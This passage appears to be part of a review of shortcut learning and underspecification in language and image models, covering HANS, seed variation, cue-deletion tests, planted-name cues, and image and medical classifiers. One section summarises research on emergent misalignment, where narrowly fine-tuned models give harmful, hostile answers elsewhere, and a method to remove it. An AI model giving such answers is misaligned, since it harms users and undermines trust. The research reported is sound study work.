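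Alavi's theorem is a partial answer to this criticism, since it guarantees that covering more cues never hurts the worst case. But the theorem is about a linear model in which the weights of the remaining cues stay the same. In these experiments, BERT came to rely more on the remaining cue, so the guarantee may not apply.

The datasets are artificial, and their designers deliberately added the second cue. Results on MNLI are similar but less dramatic. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by seven points but lowered it on Naik and colleagues' stress tests from 62.9% to 61.9%. Just Train Twice left stress-test accuracy nearly unchanged at 62.8%, while InterpoLL raised it to 66.5%, so gains on HANS can extend to other tests.

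### Do the methods narrow the spread between seeds?

A method could raise average accuracy on HANS and still produce models whose accuracy depends on the random seed, so the table gives both the overall HANS accuracy for BERT-base and the standard deviation between seeds.

| | Ravuru and Srivastava (3 seeds) | Alavi (3 seeds) | Korakakis and colleagues (5 seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 52.4% ± 1.7 | 59.0% ± 1.2 | 62.4% ± 1.3 |
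| Product of experts | 63.8% ± 4.1 | 69.8% ± 2.2 | 69.7% ± 1.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2% ± 2.1 | 58.3% ± 0.3 | 71.8% ± 0.5 |
| Rewriting, all instructions | – | 64.7% ± 1.3 | – |
| InterpoLL | – | – | 75.6% ± 0.7 |

Scores from different papers are a poor way to rank methods, because the plain models' scores differ by ten points between papers, about as much as product of experts improves on the plain model within a single paper. Training length may partly explain the difference between plain models. Ravuru and Srivastava used such large batches that five passes over MNLI took only about 1,900 updates, compared with 37,000 in the standard recipe.

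Product of experts had a wider spread than plain BERT in all three comparisons. No single comparison is convincing, because even the largest difference, 4.1 points against 1.7, would arise about one time in seven with three runs each if the true spreads were equal. The spread also inevitably widens somewhat as accuracy moves away from zero, because accuracy can't vary much when a model gets almost every non-entailed pair wrong. But there is no sign that the method makes BERT more consistent.

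The small spreads in overall accuracy for Just Train Twice are misleading. In Alavi's runs, the standard deviation was 0.3 points overall but 7.8 on the non-entailed half of HANS, compared with 2.4 for plain BERT. Runs that answered "entailment" less often gained accuracy on the non-entailed half and lost about as much on the entailed half, so their overall accuracy hardly differed. InterpoLL's spread of 0.7 might hide similar variation, since the paper gives only overall HANS accuracy.

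For RoBERTa, product of experts did reduce the spread across seeds on the lexical-overlap cases, from 5.5 points to 2.9, while average accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. RoBERTa, unlike BERT, was already getting most of these pairs right. Product of experts removes the training incentive to treat overlap as entailment, but it adds no new examples. BERT still has to learn which overlapping pairs are entailed from the same few hundred exceptions, so different seeds can still lead to different answers.

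## Whether larger language models still take shortcuts

BERT-base is tiny by current standards, and larger models do much better on HANS. But comparing them is complicated because large models are often used differently. Researchers fine-tune BERT on MNLI before testing it, so it learns whatever cues help predict MNLI's labels. A large model often gets only a *prompt*, a written instruction with perhaps a few examples, which doesn't change its weights. If a prompted model follows a cue, it must have learned to do so during earlier training.

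### Size within the BERT family

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned ten pretrained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where chance accuracy is 50%. They used two training scripts, one from a popular software library and one of their own. The table lists eight of the ten models.

| Model | Weights | MNLI, library script | HANS, library script | MNLI, own script | HANS, own script |
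|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 64.5% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 72.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-small | 29 million | 76.5% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 79.6% | 51.0% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 83.7% | 54.0% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 85.9% | 72.0% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.3% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
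| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 83.1% | 66.6% | 84.2% | 69.2% |

MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium with the library script, while HANS accuracy stays at chance. HANS accuracy then rises steeply in larger models. The number of weights doesn't fully explain this, because ALBERT-base has fewer weights than BERT-small but scores 16 points higher on HANS. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it can be deep without having many weights. Its depth or its different pretraining may matter more than the number of weights. Each result also comes from a single pretraining run, and changing only the pretraining seed can shift HANS scores.

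The two scripts gave BERT-base almost the same MNLI accuracy but HANS scores 15 points apart. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between BERT-base and BERT-large with the library script, so comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another is weak evidence about the effect of size. Both scripts used the same optimiser and similar learning rates, and Bhargava and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the difference. They stress longer fine-tuning, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also notes that BERT-base improves significantly on HANS after more than ten passes over the data.

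The narrow spread of the library runs was also misleading. Their standard deviation on HANS was only 0.8 points over three runs, but equally accurate models from the other script scored 69%, with a standard deviation of 4 points over 16 runs.

Bhargava and colleagues also tried *adapters*, small trainable components added to a network whose other weights stay fixed. On HANS, BERT-large scored 57.2% with adapters and 72.0% without them, while RoBERTa-large scored 75.9% with them and 80.0% without. Accuracy on MNLI changed by at most about a point. These are single runs, but researchers often fine-tune large models in a similar way to save memory, and an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the drop in HANS accuracy.

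### Which tests later models pass

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected 101 pairings of training and test data from recent papers. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion weights, on the training sets, using three seeds each. Fourteen pairings with test data from a different source are no longer difficult, since at least one model scores over 90% on the ordinary test and loses no more than three points on the other.

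Tests built to expose particular shortcuts remained more difficult for models. The table gives the best score by any fine-tuned model with at least 85% accuracy on its ordinary test.

| Test | Best score | Drop from that model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | none |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 21.9 |
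| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| SNLI pairs edited to change the label | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| ANLI, third round | 49.6% | 42.5 |
| PAWS, Quora questions | 50.9% | 42.2 |

The best model has solved the lexical-overlap cases, where BERT's accuracy depended heavily on the seed. The subsequence and constituent cases, where every BERT run did badly, are still hard. If a model gets all the entailed pairs right, a score of 70% means that it rejects only about 40% of the non-entailed ones. The breakdown needs some caution, because the same table lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but no model could average more than about 80% with these scores on three equal parts.

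Better training data seemed to help more than model size. After T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, was trained on a newer inference dataset called WANLI, its accuracy did not collapse on any part of HANS. But its ordinary accuracy was only 78.3%, which makes a small gap between that and its HANS accuracy easier to achieve.

Larger models were also not reliably better at simple skills. On the Quora paraphrase task, every model scored above 89%, but none exceeded 95% on even half of 53 small tests of basic abilities, such as handling negation. Scores usually rose with size and then levelled off. Llama-2 with 13 billion weights was no better than T5 with 11 billion.

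Gupta and colleagues also prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples. It failed most of the inference stress tests, but its ordinary accuracy was below 70%, so many of its errors may come from not having mastered the task.

Fine-tuning can still make a model of this size rely almost entirely on the overlap shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then on pairs generated by another copy of Llama. They expected the generated pairs to strengthen the shortcut, but HANS accuracy did not fall consistently. Among pairs with full overlap, 92% of the generated ones were labelled entailment, compared with 90% in MNLI.

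They then selected generated pairs so that every entailed hypothesis had full overlap and no other hypothesis did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap cases dropped towards zero. If the labels were correct, a rule based on meaning and one based on overlap would have fitted this training set equally well, so the drop would reflect the model's inductive bias. But nobody checked the labels, and if enough were wrong, the overlap rule would have fitted better.

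### Prompted models with words missing

Fine-tuned BERT lost surprisingly little accuracy on MNLI when researchers deleted all the nouns or verbs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the test in November 2026 with eight large models, using prompts instead of fine-tuning. Seven answered directly, and the eighth, Grok 4.7, reasoned first.

To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

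$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is the score on damaged or intact pairs and $c$ is the chance score. A model that falls from 90% to 65% on a three-label task has $R = 56$.

Damaged sentences also push models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, and its $R$ based on raw accuracy was only 22. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers adjusted them by subtracting each label's average score over all the pairs, then picked the label with the highest adjusted score. This raised DeepSeek's $R$ to 49, so much of the apparent loss came from a shift in its default answer.

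The table gives $R$ for each model. In the ANLI dataset, writers had to produce examples that a trained model misclassified. The last four columns come from new pairs that could not have been in any model's training data.

| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New MNLI-style, no nouns | New cue-free, no nouns | New MNLI-style, only nouns and verbs | New cue-free, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
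| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All seven models that answered directly kept far more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI. Fine-tuned RoBERTa showed the same contrast, with 72 on MNLI and 24 on ANLI. Shuffling the words produced a similar gap. Size made little difference between the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data.

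Memorisation is one possible explanation, because MNLI has been on the web for years and a model might recognise a pair even with words missing. OLMo's developers publish its pretraining text, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of it for exact 13-word runs from the benchmarks. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorisation were the explanation. Missing words also reduced accuracy no less on pairs whose premises appeared in the text than on the rest. However, the search would have missed paraphrased copies.

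The new pairs are a more direct test. Their premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses, either under MNLI's original instructions or under instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those whose intended label nobody disputed. Another 52 pairs, taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles, brought the total to 368.

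When nouns were removed, every model kept more of its performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones, which memorisation can't explain. With fewer than 170 pairs per style, some of the differences are too small to mean much, such as DeepSeek's 53 against 49. The reversal in the last two columns is stronger evidence. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes words like "not" and "never", and all seven models tested this way did worse on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones. If the cue-free pairs were simply harder to solve with words missing, they should have been harder in both tests.

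Large models can therefore still use MNLI's cues. As with BERT, though, deleting words doesn't show that the models depend on those cues when given the whole sentence. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on intact pairs without the cues, so they could draw the inference without them.

Models can also score well on damaged input by using facts learned in training. On a set of biomedical yes/no questions without hypothesis cues, models kept 64–89% of their performance without the evidence passage, most likely because they had already learned many of the answers.

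Grok 4.7 was the only model to keep nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It was also the only reasoning model in the experiment, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on just 400 pairs per task. They tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4o, since they used GPT-5.5 only to write test items. The experiment therefore did not cover the strongest models of late 2026, and the result for one reasoning model is a poor basis for predicting how they would do.

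### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Large models can also learn cues that are much harder to notice than single words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) tested whether a model connects a subject area with a *syntactic template*, a particular sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, proper noun, verb.

Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2 on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template with neutral wording, roughly "X is associated with Y". They then asked the models for the same facts in altered sentences. The table gives the share of correct answers.

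| Test sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual template, same words | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Usual template, key words replaced by opposites | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Usual template, random words | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Template from another type of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Switching to another type's template roughly halved accuracy, although the sentence still meant only that X and Y were connected. The largest model handled paraphrases better than the smallest but did no better with another type's template. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, so the models had learned to ignore what the connecting words meant.

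Relying on the template worked throughout the training data, since the template and the type of fact always went together. Some of the drop may be legitimate. The dataset has about two examples per subject, so the same person may appear with both a birthplace and an occupation. With neutral wording, only the template would then show which fact the question was about.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models without further fine-tuning, using prompts from a public instruction-training collection. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of tweets with synonyms in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 0.69 on "in-domain" templates to 0.36 on "cross-domain" ones. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48, while Llama-4-Maverick's stayed at 0.33.

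This evidence is much weaker than that from the fine-tuning experiment. The researchers counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model had answered the item correctly with that template, and as cross-domain otherwise. Under this definition, any model that is sensitive to wording would show a gap, even if it didn't connect templates with subjects. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they don't know whether those models were trained on the collection. They did not test any reasoning models.

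### Attention heads that respond to an actor's name

Behavioural tests like these don't show how a cue affects the model's answer. Eshuijs and colleagues traced this process in the GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on film reviews with planted actors' names. GPT-2 is only about as big as BERT-base, but like most current language models it processes text from left to right, so what it computes at a name can depend on earlier words but not later ones.

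The researchers ran the model on a review with a neutral name and on the same review with the planted name. They copied the output of one component at a time from the first run into the second and measured how the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" changed. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effects. A second round of copying showed that these heads get their information mainly from feed-forward layers, especially the first, which process each position separately.

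The shortcut therefore seems to work in two steps. Early layers turn the name into features that already favour a label, before the model has processed the rest of the review. The late heads then attend to the name and copy that preference to the final position, where the model gives its answer. Eshuijs and colleagues call them *label heads* and use them to score each token $i$:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{H}} A^{l,h}_{T,i}\cdot \mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

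The sum covers the heads $\mathcal{H}$ with a large effect on the answer. The weight $A_{T,i}$ is how strongly head $h$ in layer $l$ attends from the final position $T$ to the token. The token's representation is $x_i$, the head transforms it by $W_{VO}$, and $\mathrm{LD}$ measures how far the result favours one label over the other. A token scores highly if the heads attend strongly to it and its transformed representation strongly favours one label.

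Switching off the label heads cut the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. With the original names, accuracy changed by less than a point, so the heads had contributed little to ordinary sentiment classification. Reliance on word overlap may be harder to remove, because no single token carries that cue and the model has to compare two sentences to find it.

### Whether seeds still matter

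*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example of underspecification in the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, each with two numbers and an answer. The answer was always two more than the first number and two less than the second, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit perfectly. For the test input (17, 5), the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

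The fine-tuned model followed the first rule on 65.3% of test cases and the second on the other 34.7%, so a single model can apply different rules to different inputs when the data allow both. When every training example included an instruction to use the first number but the test cases did not, the model followed that rule on only 54.2% of cases. The training examples could be solved without the instruction, so training did not force the model to use it.

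What worked was to penalise the model for giving the training answer under a *wrong* instruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_+ - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_-)$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_+$ is the loss with the right instruction, and $\mathcal{L}_-$ is the loss with the wrong one. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the added terms. The model then followed the intended rule in at least 96% of cases, with no instruction at test time.

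The same method helped much less with a structural failure. In a medical task, some training cases included a suggested diagnosis that was right 70% of the time, so using it improved accuracy on the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 65.8% without suggestions and 37.0% with misleading ones. The new loss raised the score with misleading suggestions only to 45.2%.

Seeds can still matter a lot in larger systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a speech-recognition system built on a language model with 2 billion weights and fine-tuned it six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the seed. On new audiobook recordings, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points between runs. On Common Voice, a collection with a wider range of speakers, it varied by 8.57 points.

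All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the data. Turning dropout off left 78% to 96% of the variation in the measured group differences, which suggests that most of it came from data order. An 8-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern over three seeds, with ranges of 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on 960 more varied hours reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it.

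Ginjala and colleagues identify this as underspecification, and it fits the definition well because the audiobook test doesn't show which run will do badly elsewhere. It may not be shortcut learning, though, because nobody has found a cue that the worse runs rely on.

A fine-tuned model with 35 billion weights showed a different kind of variation, in its benchmark score rather than its trained behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of the same training scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a Greek reasoning benchmark, so a developer would notice the bad run. That run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. All three runs reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. With only three runs, the estimate of the spread is very rough, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

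### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating it as shortcut learning.

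Their argument starts with how the training examples came about. The instructions for generating the code asked for hidden vulnerabilities, as if from a malicious programmer. Every example therefore combined a task, writing insecure code, with a persona, someone who means harm. The researchers describe a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over personas $p$:

$$P(y\mid x) = \sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x)$$

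Which persona is likely normally depends on the prompt. But the malicious persona fits every training example, so fine-tuning can make it more probable for all prompts, including those unrelated to code.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, fine-tuning on it did not cause broad misbehaviour, so the code alone was not enough to produce the effect.

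To break the connection, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune the model twice. The first run shows, for each weight matrix they train, the strongest single direction of change, $uv^\top$. They take this to be the persona, because the persona is the same in every example and its effects add up, while the coding task involves many different skills. They then start again from the original model and remove that direction from every gradient $g$:

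$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

In a coding model with 32 billion weights, this reduced misaligned answers on general questions from 59.1% to zero. Most of those misaligned answers had also been incoherent, and without them the starting rate was 4.0%. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of tests, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a small chat model trained on bad medical advice, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned fell from 2.7% to 0.5%.

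The method also reduced a milder side effect. Fine-tuning on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with the extra step.

The persona is only loosely a shortcut, since it is a property of the model's answers rather than a cue in its input. Underspecification is a closer description, because the training data are compatible both with a model that writes insecure code only when asked for code and with one that is malicious everywhere, and a test of insecure coding can't distinguish them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain why training favors the second model by assuming that the persona produces much larger gradients than the task, which would make this preference an inductive bias that all runs share. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds would show whether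 models that perform equally well on the coding task differ in how far the persona spreads.

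## The same experiment with image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues ran their repeated-training experiment on image classifiers as well as on BERT. Earlier research had documented two image shortcuts in detail: recognising an object by its background, and recognising it by its surface texture instead of its shape.

### Recognising animals by their background

The well-known example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For two photographs of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

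Beery and colleagues' main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed in one place and photograph whatever animal sets them off, so the background hardly changes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new animal pictures from the same locations and 41% of those from nine other locations in the region. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although a cropped picture still contains a little background. Lighting and camera type also vary between locations. So does the mix of species, which means a network that recognises the place can make a good guess at the animal.

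Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background more carefully. They grouped some photographs from ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone labelled 40–50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

To test whether ordinary networks use this information, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted each onto a background from another picture. The new background came from a picture of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. Both versions involve pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.3% for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. It fell from 89.9% to 75.6% when they trained the same architecture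 on only the nine classes. They checked whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger size explained the smaller drop, and found no evidence for either.

Reliance on background is partly a structural failure, because the background helps to identify the object. Training on pictures with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such pictures by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original ones. However, more accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when backgrounds were misleading, so a network can score well while relying on backgrounds less than the weaker networks did.

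### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested how networks classify an object when its shape and texture point to different answers. They made 1,280 *cue-conflict images* with style transfer, which combines the outlines of one picture with the local patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and the first answer of the network ResNet-50 was "Indian elephant". Neither answer is wrong, so they took the responses that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the share that matched the shape. That share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

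Training on ImageNet does little to make networks learn the overall shape of objects. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50, which can use the whole picture, did so for 92.9%.

To test whether the architecture was at fault, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the architecture can learn to use shape. This network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%.

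Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the interpretation. They point out three flaws in the cue-conflict test:

- The "textures" contain pieces of shape. A chair texture, for example, includes recognisable parts of chairs.
- Texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

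Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% after they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% after they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel. People kept 76% on the 6 × 6 version. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% on the 6 × 6 version, so this dependence doesn't come from the architecture alone.

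The comparison between texture and shape is somewhat unfair, because by the paper's own measurements the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The 80% after smoothing may therefore understate how much the network uses texture. The 28% after shuffling is stronger evidence that the network needs more than texture, because shuffled pieces keep their texture and a network that needed only texture should have done much better.

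### Fifty ResNets and thirty BiT models

None of this research tested whether equally accurate networks rely on different cues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also took one copy of BiT, a much larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds. The ResNet-50 runs are like repeated pretraining of BERT, and the BiT runs are like McCoy and colleagues' repeated fine-tuning.

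D'Amour and colleagues used two stress tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created the first, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying everyday kinds of damage, such as blur, to ImageNet test pictures. D'Amour and colleagues used the most severe level of damage. The second, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects from unusual angles and in unusual settings. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it shares 113 classes with ImageNet, covering 18,574 pictures, and its licence forbids using it for training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

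| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 runs) | BiT (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNets' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart. Luck with the test set can't explain this spread. With 50,000 pictures, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, by the same calculation as for the HANS swaps. For BiT on low-contrast pictures, the limit is 0.22 points and the observed value was 1.9. Sharing the same pretraining on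 a huge collection of images therefore didn't remove the seed's influence on the 30 BiT models.

But most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the runs. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 points, and choosing the best seed would have recovered only about five of them. By contrast, BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap cases in HANS ranged from almost zero to about half, depending on the seed.

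The ObjectNet scores varied much less. For ResNet-50, independent errors on 18,574 pictures could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.32 points, more than the 0.2 observed, so the scores alone don't show that some runs were better than others. For BiT, the limit is 0.37 and the observed value was 0.5, which suggests a small but real difference between runs. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of the smaller ResNet-18 and could therefore estimate the real standard deviation on ObjectNet more precisely, at 0.18 points. Seeds that did well on ObjectNet had no advantage on sketches. Of the four other test sets in that comparison, only one had scores clearly related to those on sketches, and it contained many sketch-like pictures.

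Networks with similar ObjectNet scores also often labelled the same picture differently. D'Amour and colleagues compared the runs in pairs and found that two ResNets disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures but 51% of ObjectNet pictures. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Part of this increase comes from which classes ObjectNet includes, because the ResNets already disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet pictures from the classes the two datasets share. Many of the remaining disagreements are probably between two wrong answers. The ResNets mislabelled about three quarters of ObjectNet pictures, and with so many possible classes, two networks can easily make different mistakes.

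These results are clear evidence of underspecification but much weaker evidence about shortcuts. HANS was built around a particular cue, so a low score on its non-entailed pairs suggests which rule the model follows. A network can do badly on pixelated pictures without relying on any identifiable cue, because it has never seen such pictures. D'Amour and colleagues didn't test their ResNets on cue-conflict images or swapped backgrounds, which would have shown whether equally accurate runs differ in their use of texture or background.

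### Retinas and skin

Medical images contain cues that are easier to identify. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Another cue is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on drains finds patients who have already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random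 negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Relying on drains is at least partly a structural failure, because drains predict the diagnosis in the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed used for fine-tuning. The models performed almost equally well on photographs from camera types used in training. Their AUROC scores varied more on photographs from a camera type not used in training.

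The pictures from the new camera numbered only 287, and scores on a small test vary more by chance. D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a permutation test, which works roughly as follows:

1. Measure how much the models' scores vary on the pictures from the new camera.
2. Shuffle the camera labels, so that a random group of the same size takes the place of those pictures, and measure the variation again.
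3. Repeat the shuffling many times and count how often a random group produces at least as much variation as the real one.

The result was p = 0.007, meaning that random groups would rarely produce so much variation. The models therefore seem to differ systematically in how they handle the new camera, although the experiment covered only one camera and ten models.

The second medical experiment is less convincing. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to identify skin conditions from photographs and compared their accuracy across skin types, numbered from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy appeared to vary more between models for some skin types than overall, but some types had few pictures. In the permutation test, only type IV showed more variation than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.03). Even that could easily be chance, since several types were tested. With four independent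 tests, for example, at least one would give a p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time.

Neither experiment identifies the cue on which the models differ. But if equally accurate runs can perform differently in a new clinic, comparing two methods by a single run of each is unreliable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to the usual statistical comparison of medical imaging models and finds that stronger evidence is then needed to claim that one is better.

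### Vision-language models

Many newer systems answer questions about pictures in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in 15 of these vision-language models. One such shortcut is answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is visibly shining.

They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading feature might explain, and human reviewers kept 194. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 patterns. The table shows six of the models.

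| Model | Original 124 pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
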